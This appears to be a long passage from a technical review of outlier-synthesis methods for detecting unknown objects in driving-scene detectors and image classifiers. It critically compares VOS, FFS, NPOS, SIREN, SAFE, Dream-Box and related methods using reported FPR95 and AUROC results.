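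Unknown objects are harder to track than known ones. *Opening up Open-World Tracking* (2021) reports that detectors often merge several unknown objects into one box, find only part of an object or miss it. It suggests detecting objects from several frames together, instead of detecting them in each frame and linking the results afterwards.

Motion can also help identify unknown objects. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an experiment that withheld all vehicle labels from a 3D detector and replaced them with automatic labels derived from motion, which raised mAP from 48.8% to 77.1%. This teaches the detector to find the objects, which STUD does not attempt. But vehicles are common and they move, so the result is little evidence that the method would detect a mattress lying in the road.

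The most direct way to use video for rare hazards is to search large archives for them. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) tracks unknown objects through street scenes and uses the tracks to retrieve similar sequences from unlabelled video. Its real recordings consist of 20 sequences with more than 1,000 labelled frames. Such searches can involve millions of hours of recordings, so *Have We Ever Encountered This Before* (2024) selects promising scenes first.

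A moose retrieved from the archive would be a real outlier in a real street, which neither VOS nor STUD can provide. But the search has to flag the moose as unusual before anyone can train on it, so it will most easily find hazards that existing methods already detect.

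## Sampling outliers from learned models of the features

VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, but measurements on image classifiers suggest that real classes have heavier tails and less equal spreads. Several methods also synthesize features but learn the shape of the distribution from the data. For object detectors, Kumar and colleagues' Flow Feature Synthesis (FFS) replaces the Gaussians with a normalizing flow.

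### Density by change of variables

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps a region feature h to a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f until these vectors follow a standard Gaussian. The inverse of f then turns a draw from that Gaussian into a new region feature.

Because f is invertible, the density of a feature has an exact formula:

p(h) = p_z(f(h)) × |det J(h)|

Here p_z is the standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around h. Suppose a feature is one positive number and f is the natural logarithm, whose derivative is 1/h. At h = 1, z is 0 and the derivative is 1, so the feature's density is 0.40. At h = 4, z is 1.39, where the Gaussian density is 0.15, and multiplying by the derivative of 1/4 gives the feature a density of 0.04. A feature can therefore be improbable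 because its z is far from zero or because f shrinks the space around it.

A general 1,024 × 1,024 determinant is slow to compute, so flows use coupling layers. Each layer splits the vector into halves a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are small networks. This step is easy to undo because a is still available, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Kumar and colleagues chose a flow called Glow, which also mixes the components between layers. They found that two coupling layers worked best and suspect that larger flows overfit.

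FFS discards background proposals and fits one flow to the features of all known objects, without using their class labels. The full loss is:

loss = detection loss + β × (average of −log p(h)) + α × L_uncertainty

with β = 0.0001 and α = 0.1. That β is less tiny than it looks, because the log density adds up contributions from 1,024 numbers. For a standard Gaussian, −log p averages about 1,450, so the term would be about 0.15. The uncertainty loss joins only after the flow has had time to learn the features.

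In FFS, the uncertainty loss also updates the flow because the flow generates the outliers, whereas virtual outliers in VOS are fixed random vectors that the loss cannot move. The uncertainty loss falls whenever outliers become easier to recognise, so it keeps pushing them away from known objects, and only the density term counteracts this. Where the outliers end up depends on α and β, although Kumar and colleagues describe the two losses as adversaries whose conflict places outliers at the decision boundary.

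### Least likely draws and gradient steps

To make an outlier, FFS draws a few hundred vectors z, runs the flow backwards on each and keeps the least likely of the resulting features. On Pascal VOC, VOS draws 200,000 vectors per step and keeps 20.

Kumar and colleagues varied the number of samples drawn and the number of outliers kept, with COCO as the source of unknown objects. Drawing more samples helped at first and then hurt. They attribute this decline to outliers too far from the known objects. With 200 draws, keeping more than one outlier also hurt.

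That explanation works only if the determinant varies a lot between draws. If it were constant, the ranking would depend only on the length of z. A typical draw has length 32, the least likely of 200 draws about 33.8, and the least likely of 10,000 about 34.7, so a larger pool would barely change the distance.

The comparison of four flow types suggests that the determinant matters. NICE and GIN change volume by the same factor everywhere, and their FPR95 was 48.23% and 48.31%, close to the 48.22% that Kumar and colleagues measured for VOS. In RealNVP and Glow the factor can vary, and their FPR95 was lower, at 45.76% and 44.15%. Kumar and colleagues do not make this connection, and the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

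FFS also has a second sampler, which starts from ordinary draws and moves them down the likelihood gradient:

o ← o − τ × (gradient of log p at o)

It stops when the average log density of the outliers has fallen to that of the least likely real object. Kumar and colleagues call this Langevin dynamics, although the printed formula lacks the random noise that Langevin dynamics adds at each step. This table gives most of their FPR95 results on COCO (%):

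| Outliers per step | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.56 | 51.13 | 52.34 |
| 4 | 48.93 | 47.23 | 47.49 |
| 8 | 49.79 | 48.28 | 48.95 |
| 16 | 59.02 | 59.60 | 59.32 |
| 64 | 57.72 | 58.67 | 59.91 |

The step size matters much less than the number of outliers. Going from 8 to 16 outliers worsens FPR95 by about ten points and AUROC by five to eight points at every step size, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. Kumar and colleagues point out that only the average has to reach the threshold, so some outliers in a large group can stay among the known objects while others overshoot. I'd expect that to cause a gradual decline, but the drop is sudden.

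The best FPR95 from gradient steps was 47.23%, compared with 44.15% for keeping the least likely draw. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the detector also needs outliers farther from the boundary. However, the gradient steps may not have left the outliers near the boundary. If the flow had learned a standard Gaussian, one step with τ = 1 would double the vector and raise its squared distance from about 1,024 to 4,096. Even τ = 0.1 would raise it to about 1,240, slightly beyond a VOS outlier. The stopping threshold is also fragile because it depends on a single real object, which could be mislabelled.

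### Accuracy and training time

With a RegNetX-4.0GF backbone and Pascal VOC as the known classes, FFS had an FPR95 of 44.15% on COCO and 45.08% on OpenImages, three to four points lower than the published VOS figures. Its AUROC was 0.7 points higher on both. Kumar and colleagues report the FPR95 improvements as 7.58% and 6.73%, which are relative reductions. They ran their ablations on the same COCO images, so the OpenImages result is a somewhat fairer test.

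Much of this gain is possible without a flow. In the FFS paper, VOS+, a version of VOS that also checks each outlier against the other classes' Gaussians, closed more than 60% of the FPR95 gap between FFS and the paper's rerun of VOS on both test sets. The flow's remaining advantage was 1.4 points on COCO and 2.9 on OpenImages, no more than VOS's standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs.

The flow takes much less time than that check. Training FFS took 2.18 hours, slightly less than VOS and less than a third as long as VOS+.

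The gap looks larger with a ResNet-50 backbone, where FPR95 on COCO was 43.12% for FFS and 49.67% for VOS. But FFS also had a higher mAP with this backbone, 51.73% against 48.91%, whereas with RegNetX the two methods' mAP differed by only 0.3 points. Something other than the outliers may have differed between the ResNet-50 runs.

FFS also trained faster than STUD, in 2.7 hours instead of 11 on BDD100K and 8.2 instead of 11.3 on YouTube-VIS. Generating outliers with less computation can't explain the difference on BDD100K, because Du and colleagues report that STUD adds only about an hour to ordinary training there. A shorter training schedule seems more likely. On YouTube-VIS, FFS had a better AUROC than STUD (76.37% against 74.82%) but a worse FPR95 (83.06% against 81.14%).

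### One density for all classes

Kumar and colleagues argue that learning one density for all classes ensures that an outlier for one class is an outlier for the rest. This is nearly right in terms of density, because the joint density is a sum of the class densities, each weighted by how common the class is, so it cannot be low where a common class has a high density. A class that makes up one object in 1,000 could have a density up to 1,000 times the joint density, but that is a difference of only 6.9 in the natural logarithm, compared with about 88 between a typical draw and a VOS outlier.

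A joint density is also a problem because classes with more varied features have lower densities throughout. Suppose pedestrians' features vary 9% more than traffic lights' in every direction. The log density of a typical pedestrian is then about 88 below that of a typical traffic light, as low as that of the least likely of 10,000 traffic lights. A sampler that keeps the least likely draw overall would mostly pick pedestrians, including ordinary ones, and would rarely produce an outlier near the traffic lights. VOS avoids this by ranking draws within each class. Kumar and colleagues do not report which classes their outliers resemble.

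A flow may be better at producing outliers that lie between classes, which VOS's random displacements almost never do. A flow is a continuous invertible function, so it cannot split a single Gaussian into fully separate clusters. It leaves thin bridges of low density between the classes, and samples from these bridges would be outliers.

### When flows rate unfamiliar inputs as likely

Deep density models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their training images, as Nalisnick and colleagues found with images of house numbers. FFS is less vulnerable to this problem because it scores boxes by energy and uses likelihood only to rank the flow's own samples. A mistaken high likelihood could still do harm, because FFS would not choose outliers from that region and the detector would not be trained on any there.

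Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, tested a flow's likelihood on detector features directly as an outlier score. Their detector finds objects in 3D from laser scans, and the "outliers" are its false detections, such as a bush labelled as a pedestrian. On the KITTI driving dataset, the flow's FPR95 was 41.44%, worse than the 32.34% for the detector's own confidence. On the larger Waymo dataset, the flow's FPR95 was slightly better, at 38.43% against 40.08%, but its AUROC was slightly lower.

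According to Piroli and colleagues, many false detections have features very close to those of real objects. No density model can separate such features, however well it fits. This result is therefore a reason for caution about using likelihood as a score, but it is weaker evidence about whether a flow can generate useful outliers.

### Noise in an autoencoder

LS-VOS uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a feature into a shorter code and then reconstructs it. To create an outlier, it encodes a real object's feature as 128 numbers, adds noise to them and decodes the result. The noise is β × (α + u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the settings α and β control how far the outlier moves from the real feature. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the classes.

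The noise is always positive, which limits the variety of the outliers. With the default α = 0.25 and β = 1, each of the 128 numbers in the code rises by between 0.25 and 1.25. The average rise is the same for every outlier and, as a vector, is about 2.6 times as long as the random variation around it. All the outliers therefore move in roughly the same direction, and the detector could learn to recognise this shift.

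On KITTI, FPR95 was 26.47% for LS-VOS, 28.35% for VOS and 29.00% for plain Gaussian noise. The distance of the outliers seems to matter little, since FPR95 stayed between 23.37% and 26.47% across six settings that varied β a hundredfold. The default setting had the highest FPR95 of the six but the best 3D detection accuracy.

These results are weak evidence of performance on unknown objects such as a moose. The test counts a badly placed box around a real car as an outlier, and LS-VOS also trains on real false detections, the same kind of outlier it must then recognise.

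LS-VOS removes one weakness of VOS. Its uncertainty head takes the whole feature as input instead of the energy, so it can use differences between features that don't affect the class scores.

### Nearest neighbours

*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS) estimates density from the distances between features. A feature far from its neighbours is probably at the edge of its class. For each class, the method works as follows:

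1. Scale every feature to length 1 and measure its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k in the hundreds.
2. Select the 200 to 300 features with the largest distances as boundary objects.
3. Create about 1,000 candidates around each boundary object by adding Gaussian noise.
4. Keep the candidates that are farthest from their neighbours.

All the published NPOS tests are on image classification. The main one fine-tunes CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.76%, compared with 19.16% for VOS. The 5.76% appears to come from an unusually good run, because NPOS averaged 7.43% over five repetitions. VOS averaged 18.26% over its own five, so NPOS still did much better.

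NPOS's improvement over VOS comes partly from its classification loss, which pulls features towards a reference vector for their class. Adding this loss to VOS lowered its FPR95 to 15.08%, while replacing it with the ordinary loss in NPOS raised the FPR95 to 17.94%, barely better than the original VOS. Nearest-neighbour sampling seems to work well only when the classes are already compact.

The advantage also shrinks on harder problems. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 37.93%, compared with 41.32% for VOS trained with the same classification loss, and their AUROCs were almost identical (91.22% and 91.19%). That version of VOS did better than NPOS on two of the four sources of unknown images.

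A variant of NPOS measures distances across all classes together instead of class by class, much as FFS learns one joint density. Its FPR95 was 7.99%, compared with 5.76% for the class-by-class version. But repeated runs of the class-by-class version averaged 7.43%, so the choice probably makes little difference, at least for NPOS.

Results were much more sensitive to the number of candidates. FPR95 was 19.26% with 600 candidates per boundary object, 5.76% with 1,000 and 10.59% with 1,400. The optimum is suspiciously narrow, so a new dataset would probably need its own search for the best number.

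Adding noise to a boundary object can also move it back towards its class. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to help a classifier learn new classes over time, notes that some of its outliers lie among the training samples. It therefore uses a loss that penalises the resulting errors less heavily than a squared error would.

VOS keeps only 300 features per class for BDD100K, while NPOS typically uses the k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 300 or 400. Using NPOS in a driving detector would therefore require a much smaller k or longer queues, which rare classes such as trains fill slowly.

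### Clusters in place of class labels

VOS needs class labels to fit its Gaussians. Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues removed that requirement in *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis*. Their detector learns from labelled boxes without class names and estimates how well each box fits an object instead of predicting the object's class. Before every pass through the training data, k-means groups the objects' features into clusters, which serve as classes for the Gaussians, the class scores and the energy.

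This design is meant for unknown objects that never get a box, a failure better outliers cannot fix. It is therefore judged by unknown recall, averaged over several overlap thresholds, with up to 100 boxes per image. In one test, detectors were trained on X-ray images of baggage without firearms and then had to find firearms. VOS found 0.1% of them, FFS 0.8%, and the class-free detector 35.3%.

Ignoring class labels did not help on general photographs. When detectors trained on Pascal VOC were tested on COCO, recall for unknown objects was 14.8% for the class-free detector with Gaussians, 20.6% for VOS and 19.6% for FFS. FFS found slightly fewer unknown objects than VOS despite its better FPR95. On thermal images, the class-free detector found unknown vehicles that VOS missed entirely, but its recall for the known classes fell from 52.5% to 17.8%.

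The class-free detector also allows a fairly direct comparison of Gaussians and flows, because only the sampler changes:

| Known classes / unknown objects | Recall with Gaussians (%) | Recall with a flow (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC / COCO objects | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| SIXray10 X-rays / firearms | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| DBF6 X-rays / firearms and their parts | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| Thermal images / vehicles | 18.2 | 12.8 |

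The flow also did better on BDD100K, and so on both sets of ordinary photographs. To explain why it did worse on DBF6 and the thermal images, the paper suggests that flows assign likelihood by high-level object features, while the unknown objects in those sets differ from the known ones in simpler ways. That may be true, but the flow did no worse on SIXray10, where the unknown objects were firearms in X-rays, as in DBF6.

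In a separate test of the Gaussian version, drawing 300 samples per cluster worked better than drawing 10,000. FFS needs close to 300, so its smaller pool may have little to do with the flow.

### Outliers on a sphere for rare classes

When some classes are rare, the length of a feature can become misleading. *MARVEL* (2026) explains that length often increases with how common a class is, which favours common classes. Scaling features to length 1 removes this effect and places them on the surface of a sphere. The usual model there is the von Mises–Fisher distribution:

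p(z) = C × exp(κ μᵀz)

where μ is the average direction of the class, κ controls how tightly the class clusters around it and C is a constant. This is even simpler than VOS's Gaussian in one respect, because a class spreads equally in every direction around its mean. *MARVEL* warns that such assumptions can be too restrictive when classes vary in different ways.

Peng and colleagues use this distribution to place outliers in a ring around each class. With 128 numbers per feature and κ = 200, a typical object would be about 47° from the class mean and an outlier between 53° and 56°. Every class gets the same number of outliers, however rare it is, but κ is hard to estimate for a rare class. The rarest classes in one of their datasets have only five images. The average of five random directions has a length of about 0.45 instead of 0, so without a correction such a class would look tighter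 than it is and its outliers would be too close to its mean.

The experiments covered only image classification, using versions of CIFAR in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. With 100 classes, the method's average AUROC was 77.05%, compared with 76.25% for the best competing method, which trains on real outlier images. With ten classes, it was 91.65%, compared with 92.87% for another method that uses real outliers. Most of the gain came from a contrastive loss on the features. Adding a VOS-style energy loss raised AUROC by only 0.7 points with ten classes and 1.2 with 100.

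Like VOS's Gaussians, the ring is limited because it surrounds one class at a time and its outliers point in random directions. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) targets the space between classes instead. Its sampler starts halfway between the centres of two neighbouring classes and moves in a series of random pushes, favouring points far from the nearest members of both. Each stop becomes an outlier, so a single chain of stops yields outliers ranging from near to distant.

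The sampler also rejects any point that is much more probable under some class than the starting point was. This addresses the objection that an outlier for one class may be typical of another, without fitting a joint density. Li and Zhang report that the method lowers FPR95 by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100. They too tested it only on image classification, which has no background proposals or badly placed boxes.

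## Which outliers improve a detector

Du and colleagues argue that earlier methods used outliers that were either so easy that a detector learned nothing from them or too hard to separate from known objects. Virtual outliers are meant to fall between these extremes, near the class boundary. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since under the fitted Gaussian a virtual outlier lies barely farther from its class mean than an ordinary object does. A more direct test is to keep the detector fixed and change only the outliers.

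### One detector, many kinds of outlier

Du and colleagues ran this test on Pascal VOC in the VOS paper and a similar one on BDD100K video in the STUD paper. Both columns below give AUROC with a ResNet-50 backbone and unknown objects from COCO. A dash means that comparison did not include the source.

| Outliers used in training | Pascal VOC (%) | BDD100K video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score only) | 83.69 | 73.75 |
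| Real photographs | 90.18 | – |
| VOS | 88.70 | – |
| STUD | – | 85.67 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 85.98 | – |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.67 | 78.33 |
| Rejected proposals that look most like background | 77.26 | 80.94 |
| Random rejected proposals | 66.03 | – |
| All rejected proposals | 63.45 | – |
| Gaussian noise added to known objects' features | 68.02 | 83.64 |
| Blended pixels of known objects | 63.99 | 81.76 |
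| Farthest object in a nearby frame | – | 83.04 |
| Random object in a nearby frame | – | 79.61 |

Training on plain noise as outliers raised AUROC on Pascal VOC by 2.3 points over the detector trained without outliers, which is 46% of the 5.0-point gain from VOS. This is surprising because these outliers are random vectors with no connection to any class. If the noise is centred on zero, about half of each vector's numbers are negative, which never happens in a real region feature.

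The case for better-placed outliers rests on the remaining 2.7-point gap. Du and colleagues report no spread for the noise result. If that result comes from a single run that varies as much as VOS does, the gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but its size is very uncertain. They tested noise only with COCO. On OpenImages, VOS's total gain over the energy score was 2.3 points, from 82.98% to 85.23%.

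Easy outliers may help because half of the uncertainty loss is computed on real objects. This half trains the detector to lower the energy of known objects, even if the detector learns little from the outliers. Replacing the noise with one fixed vector, such as all zeros, would test this explanation.

Most of the other sources scored 6 to 22 points lower on Pascal VOC than using no outliers. The largest drop came from a second version of the pixel blending, which scored 61.23%. Du and colleagues say rejected proposals, the regions that match no labelled object, fail because they are too close to known objects. The results for the three kinds of rejected proposal fit this explanation, since the most background-like ones did best. Many of the others are presumably badly placed boxes around a known car or dog, so the detector learns to classify part of a car as unknown.

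Du and colleagues also trained the noise to push outliers away from the known features. If the problem were that outliers sat too close to those features, this should have helped, but AUROC was 66.67%, slightly below the 68.02% for fixed noise. They do not report how far the outliers moved.

On BDD100K video, every source of outliers improved on training without them, by 4.6 to 11.9 points. Adding noise to known features, which had made results 16 points worse on Pascal VOC, improved them by 10 points here, or 83% of STUD's gain. When the unknown objects came from nuImages, adding noise achieved about half of STUD's gain.

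The two comparisons share four outlier sources, which rank in nearly opposite order on the two datasets. On Pascal VOC, generated images came first, followed by background-like proposals, noisy features and blended pixels. On BDD100K, noisy features came first and generated images last, so the ranking on one dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

The explanations also conflict. The VOS paper says rejected proposals fail because they are too similar to known objects, whereas the STUD paper says they are "too simple". Neither paper measures how difficult the outliers were for the detector, so both explanations, that the outliers were too hard or too easy, are interpretations of a low score.

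Tuning may explain some of the failures. Du and colleagues trained all the Pascal VOC variants with the setup they had chosen for VOS. VOS is sensitive to the loss weight, so an outlier source that needed a smaller weight would have looked harmful in this comparison.

### Real photographs

Real outliers gave the best result on Pascal VOC, improving on the energy score by 6.5 points. VOS achieved 77% of that improvement without extra images.

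However, Du and colleagues trained the detector that used real outliers with the outlier exposure loss, which flattens the class probabilities, instead of the VOS loss. The comparison therefore changes both the outliers and the loss, so the figure for real outliers is not a reliable upper limit. The same photographs might have given a better result with the VOS loss.

The choice of photographs may have helped the real outliers. Du and colleagues took the photographs from OpenImages and removed overlap with the Pascal VOC classes, but they do not mention removing the kinds of object that appear in the COCO test images. If both sets included giraffes, for example, the detector had already seen a kind of object that the test treated as unknown.

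### Three alternatives to sampled features

Later methods avoid sampling outliers in feature space. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) pulls each known class into a tight cluster and uses no outliers. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small separate classifier on slightly altered images. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) paints strange objects directly into the training photographs.

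All the results below are for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and Pascal VOC as the known classes:

| Method | COCO: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | OpenImages: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, ordinary detector | 56.89 / 83.69 | 58.69 / 82.98 |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary detector | 52.67 / 87.14 | 53.67 / 84.54 |
| VOS | 47.53 / 88.70 | 51.33 / 85.23 |
| SIREN, distribution score | 64.68 / 85.36 | 68.53 / 82.78 |
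| SIREN, nearest neighbours | 47.45 / 89.67 | 50.38 / 88.80 |
| SAFE | 47.40 / 80.30 | 20.06 / 92.28 |
| Dream-Box, written prompts | 59.37 / 80.43 | – |
| Dream-Box, noisy prompts | 65.03 / 79.27 | – |

### SIREN

SIREN adds a small network that turns each region feature into a much shorter vector r of length 1. It gives each class a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose average direction μ training updates a little with every new object and whose concentration κ it learns. The extra loss for an object of class y is:

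loss = −log [ Z(κ_y) exp(κ_y μ_y·r) / Σ_c Z(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c·r) ]

Here Z is the constant that makes each class's density integrate to 1. If every class has the same κ, the constants cancel and the loss compares only angles. Suppose there are two classes and κ is 10. A car whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the car direction and 0.3 with the other class's direction gets a probability of 0.88 of being a car. Changing the cosines to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the probability to 0.9997, so training pulls car vectors together and away from the other class.

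This loss has no term for unknown objects. It is meant to make classes compact enough to leave most of the sphere empty, so that unknown objects fall in the gaps. At test time, SIREN scores a box either by its highest density under any class or by its distance to the k-th nearest training object.

The nearest-neighbour version's AUROC was one point higher than that of VOS on COCO and 3.6 points higher on OpenImages. Training took 2.1 hours, the same as for an ordinary detector, while VOS took 4.3 hours. A detector can therefore do at least as well as VOS on this benchmark without training on outliers.

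Much of that performance comes from the nearest-neighbour score. Applied to an ordinary detector without retraining, it gave 69% of VOS's AUROC gain over the energy score on both test sets, more than plain noise gave on COCO. Wilson and colleagues, using their own settings, found a slightly lower AUROC on COCO (86.07%) and a slightly higher one on OpenImages (85.08%). VOS still had a clearly better FPR95 than nearest neighbours on an ordinary detector, by five points on COCO in the SIREN comparison.

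SIREN's training loss shapes each class to fit a simple distribution, and its density score assumes the same distribution. Even so, on an ordinary detector the density score did worse than a nearest-neighbour score, which assumes no particular distribution.

Du and colleagues also tried both methods on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. With COCO as the source of unknown objects, VOS's AUROC fell to 54.40%, close to guessing, while SIREN reached 78.23%. They attribute VOS's failure to features that do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

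This comparison is weaker evidence against VOS than it appears. Deformable DETR scores each class separately, so the usual energy score cannot be applied directly. According to the *SIREN* appendix, the adapted VOS treated virtual outliers as negative examples in the classification loss. The nearest equivalent in Faster R-CNN, an extra class for outliers, had already done worse than full VOS. The nearest-neighbour method, which does not assume a Gaussian distribution, also reached only 62.15% on an ordinary Deformable DETR, so that detector's features were difficult for other methods too.

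### SAFE

SAFE makes its outliers from ordinary training photographs:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the detector's loss)

The gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the detector's loss. Using only its sign moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, ε. With ResNet-50, Wilson and colleagues set ε to 8, which would be about 3% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. A person would still recognise the car in the altered picture.

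The detector then processes both versions, using the boxes it predicted on the clean one. For each box, SAFE collects features from four layers of the backbone and joins them into one vector. A three-layer network learns to label vectors from the clean version as known and those from the altered version as unknown. The detector's own weights never change, so its mAP stays the same.

On OpenImages, SAFE cut FPR95 from VOS's 51.33% to 20.06%, by far the largest improvement in the table. On COCO, SAFE's FPR95 was almost the same as VOS's, but its AUROC was 8.4 points lower and fell below even that of the energy score on an ordinary detector.

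On COCO, VOS and SAFE both accept about 47% of the unknown detections at the 95% threshold. The AUROC figures imply that a random known object scores as more familiar than one of these accepted unknowns roughly 80% of the time with VOS but only about 60% of the time with SAFE. So SAFE rejects about half of the unknown objects easily but does little better than chance on the rest. With the RegNetX backbone, SAFE's AUROC rose to 87.03%, still two points below VOS.

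A classifier trained to detect small pixel changes may also detect differences in resolution or compression between datasets. That could explain why it does so much better on one source of unknown objects than on the other, but Wilson and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The choice of layers mattered more than the choice between VOS and SAFE. Switching to four other layers, chosen at random, lowered AUROC on OpenImages from 92.28% to 68.82%. Using 60 layers gave 89.88%. All these runs used the same altered images as outliers, so the difference came from the features available to the classifier.

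Each of the four layers is a convolution on a residual connection, followed by batch normalisation. A residual connection carries a layer's input past some of the processing, which helps to preserve small differences between images. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually large values. VOS uses only the region feature at the end of the network, where some of this information may already be lost.

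### Dream-Box

Dream-Box creates outliers that, unlike virtual outliers, are pictures people can inspect. It samples 5,000 Pascal VOC images and uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to replace the labelled objects one at a time. It skips boxes of 2,000 pixels or less because Stable Diffusion tends to erase small objects without replacing them.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon tried two kinds of prompt. The first is a set of 20 written descriptions of impossible objects, such as a floating, partly melted version of the class. The second is the numerical representation of the class name with Gaussian noise of size σ added. They then trained the detector with the energy score and a loss like VOS's.

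Neither version matched the energy score on an ordinary detector. The written prompts gave an AUROC of 80.43%, 3.3 points below the energy score, and the noisy prompts gave 79.27%. Isaac-Medina and Breckon describe the results as comparable to those of traditional methods. That is fair for some of those methods, but training on these outliers showed no benefit over the published energy baseline.

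A possible reason is that the detector trained on some known objects and some empty background labelled as unknown. At the best noise level, one generated "outlier" still looked like an ordinary bus, and in another image the dog had disappeared. Checking the images with a second model, as Ilyas and colleagues did for their street scenes, might have removed many of these mislabelled examples.

Isaac-Medina and Breckon also have no matching baseline. They copied the energy result from earlier work, which used different software, and did not report results for their own detector without outliers. They also trained the region proposal network to treat the painted objects as objects. If that produced more boxes on real unknown objects, their detector was tested on a different and perhaps harder set of boxes than the baseline.

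### VOS on image classifiers

Image classification is a cleaner test of the boundary claim because its benchmarks separate unknowns similar to the known classes from very different ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li worked on both VOS and this benchmark, so it is not a fully independent check.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the "near" unknowns are photographs of other objects, and the "far" ones are mostly digits, textures and scenes. These are AUROC figures, averaged over three training runs with a ResNet-18:

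| Known classes / unknowns | Energy, no outliers (%) | VOS (%) | Real outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / near | 87.58 | 87.70 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-10 / far | 91.21 | 90.83 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 / near | 80.91 | 80.93 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100 / far | 79.77 | 81.32 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 / near | 82.50 | 82.51 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet-200 / far | 90.86 | 91.00 | 89.02 |

VOS gained 1.6 points on far unknowns for CIFAR-100 and made almost no difference elsewhere. If training on its outliers helped the classifier learn where each class ends, the gain should be largest on near unknowns, but it was at most 0.12 points on those.

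Training with real outliers raised AUROC on near unknowns by more than seven points for both CIFAR datasets, so improvement was possible. On far unknowns the gains were smaller, and for ImageNet-200 AUROC fell by 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues ensured that the training outliers shared no classes with the test images. But the outliers used for CIFAR and one of the two near test sets both come from ImageNet, so some of the benefit may come from similar photography.

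Du and colleagues had reported a larger effect on CIFAR-10, with VOS raising average AUROC from 91.88% to 94.06%. Their six test sets included a resized version of the LSUN scene images, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because visible artefacts make detection trivial. Du and colleagues also used a different network. Either the test set or the network could explain the larger effect. Isaac-Medina and colleagues' results with a retrained CIFAR-10 classifier also suggested a small gain.

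It is unclear why VOS should help a detector more than a classifier. The detector's energy score may have more room for improvement, since a nearest-neighbour score also beats it easily.

### How difficult an outlier should be

Some experiments vary outlier difficulty within one method, and intermediate difficulty generally worked best. SAFE worked best with ε between about 4 and 8. Dream-Box's noisy prompts did best at σ = 2.5, out of five values from 0.01 to 5. STUD did best with proposals from the middle of the energy range.

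A peak in performance at moderate alteration is weak support for the boundary claim, because almost any theory predicts one. An unaltered "outlier" is a known object with the wrong label, and an extremely altered one is so easy to recognise that a classifier has little to learn from it. The width of the peak is more informative, and for SAFE it is broad, since only very large values of ε gave a worse FPR95 than VOS.

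Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) offers a more specific test on image classifiers. The method computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the image and adds a multiple of it to the pixels. This damages the parts of the image that define the object, yet makes the classifier more confident in the original class. Training then pushes the classifier towards giving all classes equal probability on these images.

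Adding the gradient produced useful outliers but subtracting it did not, even though both change the pixels by the same amount. Subtraction lowers the classifier's confidence, which makes the outliers easier. This is the best evidence here that an outlier's difficulty can itself make it useful.

The gains also appeared on a benchmark of car models, where the unknowns are other cars and so very similar to the known classes. Regmi's method ranked first among more than 30 methods there, while VOS and several other training methods did worse than plain softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier. Some of Regmi's advantage may come from another change, which standardises each feature vector and so fixes its length.

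SAFE works even though its alteration raises the detector's loss, which usually means lowering the correct class's score. This seems to contradict the result on subtraction. The likely reason for the difference is that SAFE trains a separate classifier on backbone features, while Regmi trains the image classifier itself through its class scores. The same altered car can be easy to separate in one set of features and impossible in another, so an outlier's difficulty depends on the features used.

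For VOS-style training on Pascal VOC, outliers that are too hard seem to hurt more than outliers that are too easy. Plain noise, the easiest source, was 2.7 points behind VOS, while the sources that Du and colleagues consider too close to known objects were 11 to 25 points behind. This suggests that easy outliers are safer, although BDD100K video showed no such pattern. The VOS sampler could be used to test this directly, since a draw can be stretched to any Mahalanobis distance. One could train detectors with outliers at distances of 20, 35, 50 and 100 from the class mean and keep everything else the same.

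## Results on BDD100K and other driving data

Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 44.27% for VOS on unknown objects from COCO, using a ResNet-50 backbone and BDD100K as the source of known objects. They reported 52.18% for STUD, which takes its outliers from video, also with BDD100K and COCO. The two experiments used different training images, classes and test images, so the eight-point gap in favor of VOS is not a direct comparison of the methods.

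### Two experiments on BDD100K

| | VOS experiment | STUD experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 69,853 single images | 273,406 video frames |
| Test images with known objects | 10,000 | 39,973 |
| Known classes | 10 | 8 (no traffic lights or traffic signs) |
| Test images with unknown objects | COCO (1,880), OpenImages (1,761) | COCO (1,914), nuImages (2,100) |
| Training iterations | 90,000 | 52,500 |

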